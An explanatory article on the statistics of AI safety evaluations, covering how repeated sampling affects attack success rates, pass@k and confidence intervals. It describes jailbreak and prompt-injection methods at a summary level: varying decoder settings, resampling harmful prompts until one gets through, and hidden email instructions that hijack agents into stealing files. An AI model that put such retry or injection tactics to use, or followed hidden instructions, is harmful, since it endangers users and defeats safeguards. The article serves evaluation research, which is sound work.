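# Reporting uncertainty when safety evaluations sample many responses per prompt

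## What repeated sampling in a safety evaluation measures

A safety evaluation of a language model sends the model harmful or adversarial prompts and counts how often it complies. The result is usually a percentage, known in papers on red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) as an attack success rate, or ASR. Many evaluations send each prompt once, but others send it several times because the same model may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next.

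Sampling a prompt repeatedly yields more information about it but makes the reported percentage ambiguous. If a prompt draws 2 harmful responses in 10 tries, an evaluator can count it as one fifth of a harmful result or as a full one, and that choice can make the percentage several times higher or lower. It also changes the uncertainty around the percentage, since ten responses to one prompt are not ten independent tests of the model. According to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, evaluation pipelines often treat models as deterministic functions and so don't account for this problem.

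### Why the same prompt gets different responses

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. As Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The decoder, the software that picks the tokens, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model scores the vocabulary again after each new token is added to the text, so a refusal and a harmful answer can diverge at a single early token.

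The temperature, T, controls how random the sampling is. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If the only candidates are a token that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer, and the refusal token scores 2 points higher, the decoder picks the answer token about 12% of the time at temperature 1 and about 2% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 it always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

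On most servers, greedy decoding does not give the same text every time, though in principle it should. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model at temperature 0 produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The completions differ because computers round when they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits of a token's score. Servers change that order with the number of requests they process together. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the last digits determine which one is chosen. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same effect in production systems and offline tests.

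Responses to the same prompt can differ in wording but receive the same safety label. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, with five runs per prompt at each of four temperatures. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text on all five runs for 73% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%. The label (refuse, partly comply or comply) changed on only 5% of prompts for Llama and 9% for Qwen, and some of those changes came from the model that assigned the labels. At temperature 1, the label changed on about 23% of prompts for both. A low temperature therefore reduces variation but does not guarantee safe behavior. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports harmful responses at every temperature tested.

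Agents, which are models that also search, run code or call other software, have other sources of variation. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a webpage or database can change between runs even when the random seed is fixed.

### The judge and the table of results

A judge has to decide whether each response is harmful. The judge may be a person, a rule such as a search for refusal phrases, or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as a function that takes a response and its prompt and returns 1 if the response meets the criteria for a successful attack, and 0 otherwise. A successful attack is a failure of the model being tested.

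A success rate always depends on both the model and the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times without changing the wording. A keyword rule found at least one success for every request, while a language model applying a written rubric found at least one for half of them. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that the judge is only a proxy for the criteria evaluators care about, and its mistakes can build up as the number of responses grows.

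With M prompts and n responses to each, the judge's labels fill a table of M rows and n columns. Three rows might look like this:

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Successes (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

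Each row's prompt has an unobserved success probability θ (theta), the chance that one fresh response to that prompt is a success. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* that unlimited responses would reveal θ exactly. With n responses, an evaluator has only the estimate c/n, which can be far from θ. For example, a prompt with θ = 5% gives ten safe responses in a row about 60% of the time, so a row of zeros does not show that θ is zero. If the judge gives varying labels to the same text, θ describes the model and the judge together.

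### Two models with the same average

Two invented models, A and B, show how much the treatment of the table matters. Each gives n = 10 responses to each of the same M = 100 prompts.

| Successes out of 10 | Prompts, Model A | Prompts, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Total successes in 1,000 responses | 100 | 100 |

Model A is safe on most prompts and nearly defenseless on ten. Model B has no prompt that succeeds more than three times in ten, but weak spots on more than half of the set. Evaluators have four common ways of turning such a table into a result:

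- The average rate is the mean over prompts of the share of responses that are successes, which is 10% for both models.
- The any-success rate is the share of prompts with at least one success among the n responses drawn, which is 20% for A and 60% for B.
- Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k fresh attempts, averaged over prompts (red-teaming papers also write it ASR@k or ASR@N).
- The spread across prompts is the distribution of θ itself, which an evaluator can plot or condense, for instance into the share of prompts that succeed more than half the time: 10% for A and none for B, going by the observed shares.

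Real models show the same pattern. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses per prompt from two Llama 2 chat models, at each of 49 decoder settings, on 100 harmful prompts. The chance that a single response succeeds stayed near 20% on average, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. Raising the temperature lowered θ for many prompts and raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others, so the results became less like Model A's and more like Model B's.

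Some developers report both the average rate and the any-success rate. According to VentureBeat, the system card (the safety documentation that comes with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 does this for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Red-teamers made 10 attempts in each of 129 web environments. The card gives the share of all attempts that succeeded and the share of environments where at least one attempt succeeded. Here, environments correspond to prompts.

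An estimand is the exact quantity that a reported number is meant to estimate. The average rate and the any-success rate have different estimands, and much confusion comes from calling both of them "the attack success rate". Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison in which one jailbreak method (a way of getting a model to do what it would normally refuse) scored 89% and a rival scored 31%. The 89% was based on the best of 392 responses to each prompt, and the 31% on a single response. If one response has a 1% chance of success, 392 responses have a 98% chance of containing at least one success, so the gap is little evidence of which method works better. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one.

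### What one response per prompt can miss

Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, tested how the number of responses sampled per prompt affects the measured jailbreak rate. They used prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, and drew one to five responses per prompt from four small open models (distilgpt2, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Gemma). They labeled the responses with simple rules that look for refusals and for harmful or instruction-like content, and counted a prompt as a successful jailbreak if any of its responses was labeled as one. The measured rate rose with the number of responses, with most of the increase coming by about the third. Luo and Gowda conclude that testing with a single output "systematically underestimates" vulnerability, and they recommend about three responses as a practical compromise.

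Luo and Gowda's conclusion holds if vulnerability means the share of prompts with at least one success, but not if it means the average success rate. The first measure can only stay level or rise as an evaluator adds responses to the same prompts, so some rise was certain as soon as any prompt had mixed results. A single response per prompt does not underestimate the average rate. If the observed shares for Models A and B were their true probabilities, one response to each of the 100 prompts would produce 10 successes on average for either model, matching the true rate of 10%. But the evaluator would not see the difference between the models. A single pass would miss, on average, 10 of A's 20 weak prompts and 50 of B's 60. Luo and Gowda's evidence is also limited for the safer models, with only 4 successful outputs from Gemma in their analysis of wording.

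The advice to stop at three also does not carry over to rarer failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful queries. With one greedy response per query, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe, and each gave a harmful response to 1.6% of queries. Over 10,000 responses, the share of queries with at least one harmful response reached 74.0% for Llama and 63.9% for Qwen. Part of the increase may come from the change in temperature, which was 0 for the single responses and 1 for the repeated ones. But the models' ranking also changed as the repeated samples accumulated. Llama looked safer until about 1,000 responses per query, and Qwen looked safer after that.

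A single response can also mislead about individual prompts. With one response, a prompt's measured failure rate can only be 0 or 1 (*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, 2026). Larsen found that one response from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority label over five runs at the same temperature for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Some mismatches make a prompt look safer than it is and others make it look less safe, so they can partly cancel in an average over hundreds of prompts, but they still cause errors in a developer's list of prompts that need fixing.

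### How far to trust the number

Any rate estimated from a limited number of responses will differ from its estimand. If an evaluator could repeat the whole evaluation many times, the estimates would vary by chance. The standard error is the typical distance this variation puts between an estimate and its estimand. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a method whose ranges contain the estimand in 95% of repetitions. The usual interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

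The quickest calculation for Models A and B assumes that all 1,000 responses are independent, each with a 10% chance of success. This gives a standard error of √(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points, and an interval from 8.1% to 11.9% for both models. But responses to the same prompt tend to agree. After one success on a prompt from Model A, the chance that the next response to that prompt succeeds is far higher than 10%. The 1,000 responses therefore form 100 clusters, one for each prompt. The design effect, which is the ratio of an estimate's true variance to its variance under independence, corrects for this clustering.

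The right interval also depends on which prompts the claim is about. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The same distinction applies to harmful prompts. A fixed-prompt interval concerns the model's rate on these 100 prompts, so only the responses vary by chance. A wider-population interval concerns all prompts of the kind sampled, so it must also account for chance in which 100 were picked. *New Report*, the summary that NIST (the US standards institute) published alongside the work, notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not on the wider population.

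Whether A and B differ depends on the estimand. Their average rates are both 10%, although the intervals allow for a real difference in either direction. B looks three times as vulnerable as A by the any-success rate, but only A has a problem by the share of prompts that succeed more than half the time. An evaluator who calls one of them safer has to say which estimand the claim concerns, and then check whether chance alone could produce a gap of that size between two models given the same 100 prompts.

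## Reporting the average rate across responses

The average rate is the mean of the per-prompt shares of successes. If the first prompt has c₁ successes in n₁ responses, and so on up to prompt M, the formula is:

average rate = (c₁/n₁ + c₂/n₂ + … + c_M/n_M) / M

The average rate is (10 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8) / 100 = 10% for Model A and (40 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.3) / 100 = 10% for Model B.

For language model evaluations in general, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends sampling each question several times and using the mean as the question's score. The evaluation software Inspect does this through a setting called "epochs", according to Anthropic's plain-language summary of the paper, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024).

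### What the average rate estimates

The average rate estimates the chance that one request, picked at random from prompts of this kind and sent once, gets a harmful response. Multiplying it by a number of requests gives the expected number of harmful responses. A developer who expects 1,000 requests like those in the test should expect about 100 harmful responses from either Model A or Model B. This total doesn't depend on how θ varies across the prompts. The same arithmetic works for rare failures. In an example from Angell and colleagues, a model with a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query answers a million queries a day and would produce about one harmful output a day.

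The average rate doesn't rise merely because an evaluator draws more responses. For any n set in advance, c/n equals θ on average, so a lab that draws 5 responses per prompt and a lab that draws 50 are estimating the same quantity, the second more precisely. The any-success rate estimates a different quantity for each n. Interpreting Model A's any-success rate of 20% means assuming an attacker who tries every prompt exactly ten times, while the average rate requires no assumption about how often anyone retries.

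Some evaluators report both an average and a measure that depends on retries. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) gives the mean success rate over three runs and pass@3 for the same 50 requests. Both measures show a large loss of safety, but the size of the loss differs between them.

The average rate depends on the mix of prompts. Larsen's 876 harmful prompts include 112 about copyrighted material, which had a compliance rate of 45.9%. Replacing those with prompts that always get a refusal would lower the average by almost 6 percentage points. Angell and colleagues also found that rewriting a query, even with no intent to attack, can change its chance of harm by several orders of magnitude. The average describes ordinary use only if the prompts resemble what people send.

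An average rate can also combine results from different model settings. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% (± 0.29%) of single-turn requests that violated its usage policy. That is the midpoint of 98.45% in the standard mode and 99.06% with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. For someone who uses only the standard mode, the failure rate is 1.55%, compared with 1.24% overall.

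### Averaging and pooling

An evaluator could also pool all the responses and divide the total successes by the total responses. If every prompt has the same number of responses, this gives the same result as averaging the per-prompt rates. Otherwise, the two results can differ widely. Suppose one prompt gets a single response, which is a success, and another gets 99 responses, all failures. Pooling gives 1 success in 100 responses, or 1%. Averaging gives (1/1 + 0/99) / 2, or 50%.

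Pooling gives every response the same weight, so the second prompt counts 99 times as much as the first. That makes sense if the counts reflect how often people send each prompt, but usually they reflect only how the evaluator ran the test. Averaging the per-prompt rates gives every prompt the same weight, which matches the estimand. But the 50% estimate is unreliable because half of its weight is on a single response, and a prompt with θ = 5% would produce that success one time in twenty. To get a more reliable estimate, the evaluator needs to sample more responses to the first prompt rather than change the formula.

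Response counts often differ between prompts because evaluators collect more responses on the topics that worry them most. Suppose an evaluator had planned 100 responses instead of 10 for ten of Model A's prompts, and these turned out to be the ten with an 80% success rate. The pooled rate would be 820 successes in 1,900 responses, or 43%, while the average rate would stay at 10%.

Counts can also differ because a request times out or a judge returns an unusable label. Larsen excluded such labels, which made up less than 0.1% of cases. Losses that small hardly matter, but larger ones could bias both methods if harmful responses were more likely than safe ones to go missing. Miller also warns against calculating a standard error from the pooled responses, because that would ignore the clustering by prompt.

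### Fixing the number of responses in advance

Many attack methods stop sampling responses to a prompt after the first success. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a common formula for the attack success rate allows this, because it depends only on whether any response to the prompt was a success. Stopping early saves money without changing that rate, but it biases the share of successful responses per prompt upward.

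Suppose a prompt has θ = 10% and a limit of ten responses. If the first response is a success, the evaluator stops and records a share of 1/1, or 100%, although nine more responses would probably have lowered the share. If the first success comes on the fourth response, the share is 1/4. But if the early responses happen to be refusals, the evaluator keeps sampling until a success occurs or the limit is reached. Over all possible outcomes, the recorded share averages 23.5%, more than twice the true value.

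The size of the bias depends on θ, so stopping early can make models with the same average rate appear to differ. The following table shows the expected results for Models A and B if their observed shares were their true probabilities.

| Procedure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten responses to every prompt | 10% | 10% |
| Stop at first success, average the shares | 12.9% | 19.7% |
| Stop at first success, pool the responses | 2.2% | 6.3% |

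Pooling the responses biases the average rate in the opposite direction, because the most vulnerable prompts succeed quickly and so contribute few responses.

An evaluator who wants the average rate should therefore set n before the run and draw all n responses whatever the results. The number can differ between prompts as long as it does not depend on the results. If a run has already stopped early, the share of first responses that are successes is still an unbiased estimate of the average rate, because every prompt has a first response.

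A similar bias arises when researchers build a set of attack prompts by keeping each one that succeeds once. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) notes that some of these prompts succeeded by luck and will fail on later attempts, so the reported rate is too high.

Attacks that rewrite the prompt after each refusal need different treatment because each version of the prompt has its own θ. For one such attack, *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* reports how many of the 50 requests succeeded in one adaptive search, rather than an average over repeated runs.

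### Lowering the temperature to reduce noise

Miller advises evaluators with noisy results not to lower the sampling temperature unless they want to study the model at the lower temperature.

The variance of the scores (a measure of spread, equal to the square of the standard deviation) has two parts. The variance between questions comes from differences in θ, and the variance within questions comes from randomness in the responses. Drawing more responses per question reduces the variance within questions but doesn't change the variance between them. Lowering the temperature also reduces the variance within questions, but it can increase the variance between them.

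Miller's example is a true-or-false test that the model answers with a single token. At temperature 1, the probability θ of a correct answer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the variance within questions is 1/6 on average. At temperature 0, the model always gives the more likely answer, so every θ above one half becomes 1 and every θ below one half becomes 0. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between questions triples to 1/4.

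With one response per question, the total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures. With ten responses at temperature 1, the variance within questions falls to 1/60 and the total to 1/10. At temperature 0, the total stays at 1/4 however many responses the evaluator samples.

A lower temperature can also change the average. In Miller's second example, θ ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the mean score is 2/3 at temperature 1 but 3/4 at temperature 0. The change could be greater in a safety evaluation, where θ is low for most prompts. Suppose that one early token decides whether a response is harmful, and that the observed shares for Models A and B are their true probabilities at temperature 1. At temperature 0, Model A would still score 10%, since its ten prompts at 80% would rise to 100% and its ten at 20% would fall to 0%. Model B would refuse every prompt, because none of its prompts has a θ above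 30%. The evaluator would report a rate of 0% for B, but people using it at temperature 1 would get a harmful response to one in ten of these requests.

Miller's point about variance concerns the wider-population interval. Lowering the temperature does narrow a fixed-prompt interval, but the interval then describes the model's rate at the lower temperature, and people may use the model at a different temperature.

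Real models don't behave exactly like these examples. Across Larsen's four models, the average compliance rate was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1, possibly because the responses were less coherent. Greedy decoding also leaves some noise, but this may have little effect on the average. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), the verdict changed between greedy runs in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, and the changes nearly cancelled out.

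Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical deployments because the model's decisions are more consistent there. Miller's advice is about measurement, so the two don't conflict. A developer who plans to run a model at temperature 0 should test it at temperature 0. Miller also suggests removing the variance within questions by reading the probability of the correct answer directly from the model's token probabilities. That works when the answer is a single token, but most safety evaluations need a judge to read a whole response.

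### Ordinary use and persistent attack

The main objection to the average rate is that it doesn't distinguish Model A from Model B. Both have an average rate of 10%, but Model A's any-success rate is 20% and Model B's is 60%.

Attacks on real systems can also succeed much more often when the attacker retries. VentureBeat reports, from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, that a prompt injection attack against a system with a graphical interface and no safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. The second figure can't be calculated from the first. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed.

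Defenders of the average rate can reply that it measures harm from ordinary use rather than persistent attack. If 1,000 people each send one of these prompts once, A and B will produce about the same number of harmful responses, so they should get the same score. A higher score for B would overstate the harm these people should expect from it.

This reply is convincing for requests that people tend to send once, such as a medication question that a model might answer dangerously. It is weaker for the openly harmful requests in many safety benchmarks, because someone who wants a harmful answer has a reason to try again after a refusal. Even in ordinary use, the average doesn't show how harmful responses are distributed across prompts. Anyone who sends one of Model A's ten worst prompts will get a harmful response about 80% of the time.

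## Counting a prompt as a success if any response is harmful

The any-success rate, 20% for Model A and 60% for Model B, measures how vulnerable a model is to an attacker who retries. It counts a prompt that succeeds once in ten responses the same as one that succeeds eight times.

### Why one success can be enough

For some harms, the refusals before a success make no difference. A person who gets working instructions for a weapon on the tenth try can keep them and pass them on, just like someone who got them on the first. Prompt injection is similar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same email with hidden instructions to a thousand inboxes. Each agent that summarizes one of those inboxes gives the attacker another chance, and a single leak of private messages may be enough.

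Retrying also takes little effort in many settings. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured the effect of retrying on an agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's January 2025 blog post, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, describes five malicious tasks that hidden instructions tried to make the agent carry out. They ranged from emailing a stranger an innocuous message to stealing a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate over the five tasks rose from 57% with one attempt per attack to 80% with 25.

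Since 25 attempts raised the success rate only to 80%, some attacks must have had a close to zero chance of succeeding on each attempt. Repeating the attacks therefore helped to separate those that sometimes fail from those that almost always fail, which a single attempt can't do.

Nguyen and colleagues found a larger change when they sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2-7B. With one response per request, none of their three judges found a success, but with 100 responses per request, the rubric judge found at least one success for 50% of requests. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful responses improbable without ruling them out. They present this as a hypothesis because some of the extra successes could be incoherent text that the judge accepted. One of them read the responses and estimated, by an informal standard, that about 42% of requests had a real success.

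An average rate isn't enough to determine the any-success rate. In one test from the system card, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 61 malicious coding requests, ran each 10 times, and reported a refusal rate of 90.3%, which means about 59 of the 610 responses were not refusals. The any-success rate would be about 10% if those responses all came from six requests, and 97% if they came from 59 different requests.

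The case for the any-success rate is weaker when attackers can't retry freely. CAISI recommends testing with multiple attempts for applications where repeated attacks are possible. A provider that suspends accounts after a few flagged requests may stop an attacker well before the tenth attempt. The case is also weaker when the attacker can't recognize a success. Refusals are easy to spot, but a novice who gets three different sets of instructions may not know which one works. This problem doesn't arise in prompt injection, because the agent carries out the harmful action itself.

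### How the rate grows with the number of responses

For a prompt with success probability θ, the chance that one response is safe is 1 − θ. If the responses are independent, the chance that all n are safe is (1 − θ) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − θ)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

Independence here means that the result of one response doesn't affect the chance of success for the next. This is a reasonable assumption for separate requests with the same wording. Responses to the same prompt tend to agree only because they share the same θ, which the formula already takes into account. The formula doesn't apply to attacks that rewrite the prompt after each refusal.

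The chance grows quickly even when θ is small:

| θ | 1 response | 10 responses | 50 responses | 392 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At first, the chance is close to n times θ, so doubling the number of responses nearly doubles it. It passes 50% when n is about 0.7/θ, which is 70 responses when θ is 1% and 700 when θ is 0.1%. It then levels off because it can't exceed 100%.

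The formula describes a single prompt. To get the expected any-success rate for a whole set, an evaluator has to apply it to each prompt's θ and then average the results. Nguyen and colleagues warn that applying it to the average θ generally gives a different answer. Models A and B both have an average rate of 10%, for which the formula gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, but their any-success rates are 20% and 60%.

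The shortcut gives the highest expected rate possible for a given average, and a model reaches it only if every prompt has the same θ. When θ varies, many of the extra responses go to prompts that have already succeeded or almost never will. Model B's rate is close to 65% because its prompts have fairly similar values of θ, while Model A's rate is far lower because its successes are concentrated in 20 prompts.

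### An interval for the any-success rate

The any-success rate has a simple confidence interval because each prompt gives one yes-or-no result. Suppose an evaluator picks a prompt at random from all prompts of a certain kind, draws n responses and checks whether any is a success. The chance of a yes is the average of 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ over all prompts of that kind, where θ is the chance that a single response to a given prompt is a success. If the evaluator picks M prompts independently, the number of yeses follows a binomial distribution. The interval needs no correction for correlation among responses to the same prompt, because they are combined into one result.

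A good choice for such data is the Wilson interval, the name that NIST's statistics handbook also uses. It contains every value of the true rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error comes from the candidate value and not from the observed rate. If p is the observed rate and z is 1.96, its two ends are:

[p + z²/(2M) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/M + z²/(4M²))] / (1 + z²/M)

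For Model A, p is 0.20 and M is 100, so the interval runs from 13% to 29%. At the lower end, a true rate of 13.3% would give a standard error of √(0.133 × 0.867 / 100), or 3.4 percentage points, and adding 1.96 standard errors to 13.3% gives the observed 20%. For Model B, the interval runs from 50% to 69%.

The usual interval would be nearly the same here, at 12% to 28% for A and 50% to 70% for B. But it fails when no prompt succeeds, because its standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, even though 100 prompts can't prove that a model is perfectly safe.

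Both Wilson intervals are for ten responses per prompt. Drawing 50 would change the estimand and wouldn't necessarily narrow the interval. Only adding prompts reliably narrows it, and halving the width takes about four times as many prompts. Nguyen and colleagues measured 50% from 5,000 responses, but these came from only 50 requests, so the Wilson interval is 37% to 63%.

These intervals describe a wider population of prompts and assume that the prompts were drawn independently. Ten rewordings of one request would not count as ten independent prompts. Nguyen and colleagues used a version of their benchmark from which earlier researchers had removed near-duplicates. For a claim about only these 100 prompts, the binomial interval is wider than necessary. Some of Model A's prompts would almost certainly succeed in any run of ten responses and others almost certainly would not, so the count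 would vary less between runs than the number of heads in 100 coin flips.

### Why the rate needs its number of responses

An any-success rate can't be interpreted without n, because sampling more responses can raise it even if the model hasn't changed. Every prompt with θ above zero will eventually produce a harmful response, however small θ is, so the rate approaches the share of such prompts as n grows. A larger n also gives the judge more chances to mislabel a safe response as harmful, and one such mistake is enough to count the prompt as a success.

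Results for current models show how misleading a missing n could be. Anthropic's system card gives the chance that a prompt injection attacker succeeds within a certain number of attempts, as measured by the security company Gray Swan:

| Attempts | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| 15 | 1.0% | 4.8% |

Fable 5.1 has the lower rate in every row. But if one report gave only Fable's 1.0% and another gave only Opus's 0.4%, and neither mentioned the number of attempts, Opus would look more than twice as safe.

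A reader who knows n can interpret a reported rate but can't work out the rate for a different n. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent tries at fixed targets, the success rate for a single attempt could be as low as 7%, if every target were equally vulnerable, or as high as 50%, if attempts always succeeded against half of the targets and never against the other half.

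The choice of n can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two jailbreak methods on the model Vicuna-7B. DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request, and a rewriting method succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both methods had at most five responses per request, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The researchers also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the limit on responses doesn't explain the whole reversal. They add that methods with the same number of responses can still differ in effort, since some use other models to prepare their prompts.

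Nguyen and colleagues recommend comparing methods at the same stated number of responses and plotting the success rate against that number where possible. Pass@k follows the first recommendation by fixing the number of attempts, k, separately from the number of responses drawn.

### How aggregation distorted published comparisons

The comparison of 89% with 31% that Chouldechova and colleagues criticize comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. Huang's team developed Generation Exploitation, which keeps the harmful prompt fixed and varies the decoder settings. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they drew 8 responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per prompt. A scoring model picked the response that looked most harmful, and the judge labeled only that one. The rival method, GCG, adjusts the prompt over 500 steps, and Huang's team drew a single response to the final version.

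Chouldechova and colleagues found that the result changed only modestly when the judge checked every response instead of only the one the scoring model picked, so the 89% is close to an ordinary any-success rate. They suggest that a fairer test would have given GCG 392 attempts too, using 392 of the 500 prompt versions it produced along the way.

The original experiment also couldn't show whether the decoder settings mattered, because it changed the settings and repeated the sampling at the same time. Chouldechova and colleagues separated the two by drawing 49 responses per prompt at each setting, and they added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0 to the original range, which stopped at 1.0. The any-success rate rose with temperature, while the one-response rate stayed nearly flat. They conclude that the high success rates came from combining more varied output with many repetitions, and that this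 partly contradicts the original claim that some decoder settings make models more vulnerable. The evidence is less clear for the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, whose one-response rate rose more noticeably with temperature.

The any-success rate can rise while the average stays flat. Suppose a higher temperature raises θ from 0% to 2% for ten prompts and lowers it from 60% to 40% for one prompt. These changes cancel out in the average. But a prompt with a θ of 2% has a 63% chance of at least one success in 49 responses, so about six of the ten prompts become successes. The prompt that fell to 40% is still practically certain to succeed at least once.

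The same problem affects the baselines that researchers use to show that a jailbreak works. Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, counting a method as successful on a prompt if any of about 50 attempts succeeded. For their baseline, they used the same prompts without a jailbreak and sampled only one response per prompt. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline scored 31% and the best jailbreak scored 88%, but most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60%.

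Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 unaltered prompts from that study to the same model 50 times each at temperature 2.0. The any-success rate was 83%, so resampling the unaltered prompts did about as well as the best jailbreak and better than most of the other jailbreaks.

The 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable because the two teams used different judges, though Chouldechova and colleagues expected the judges to agree on most responses. A temperature of 2.0 is also far above what most people use. Many of the 160 prompts were not really harmful. One asked how adult content creators manage their online presence, and of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's usage policy. The 83% therefore overstates how often the model did something dangerous, but so do the jailbreak scores, which come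 from the same prompts.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these rates don't show how safe current models are. But the lesson about aggregation applies to any model whose responses vary. A researcher who reports the best of 50 attempts for a jailbreak should also report the best of 50 for the unaltered prompt, with the same model settings and judge. Otherwise, the researcher credits the jailbreak with successes that repetition alone would have produced.

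Readers often can't tell which rate a paper reports. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of the attack success rate were often ambiguous and that the published code often left out the calculation. Even the name "Top-1" has two meanings. In Chu's study, it is the share of prompts on which at least one attempt succeeds. In the paper that introduced the GPTFuzzer jailbreak, it is the success rate of the best attack template over all prompts. If three templates each worked on a different tenth of the prompts, the first definition would give 30% and the second 10%.

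Such differences are hard to correct after publication. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing records were not detailed enough for their reanalysis. If an evaluator publishes the label, prompt and settings for every response, others can calculate the average rate, or the any-success rate for a smaller n, without running new experiments.

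## Estimating the chance of success within k attempts

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k fresh attempts. Here k is the number of attempts the attacker makes, which can differ from n, the number of responses the evaluator draws per prompt. Two labs that draw 10 and 50 responses per prompt can therefore estimate the same quantity by both reporting pass@5. Their any-success rates would estimate different quantities because those depend on n.

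### Why a rate should name its budget

*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of attempts can affect a comparison between defenses. The researchers attacked the model Gemma-2-9B 100 times on each of 100 harmful behaviors, with two defenses. One defense told the model to check each request itself before answering, and stopped 99.8% of individual attempts. The other used a separate classifier to screen requests, and stopped 95.6%. The self-check therefore let through about one twentieth as many individual attempts as the classifier. Within 100 attempts, however, the attacker succeeded at least once on 12 behaviors against the self-check and on 10 against the classifier.

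The number of attempts, k, should be based on how people will use the model. For example, it could be the number of flagged requests a provider allows before suspending an account. If nobody knows this number, an evaluator can report results for several values of k. An evaluator who reports only one value should choose it before seeing the results.

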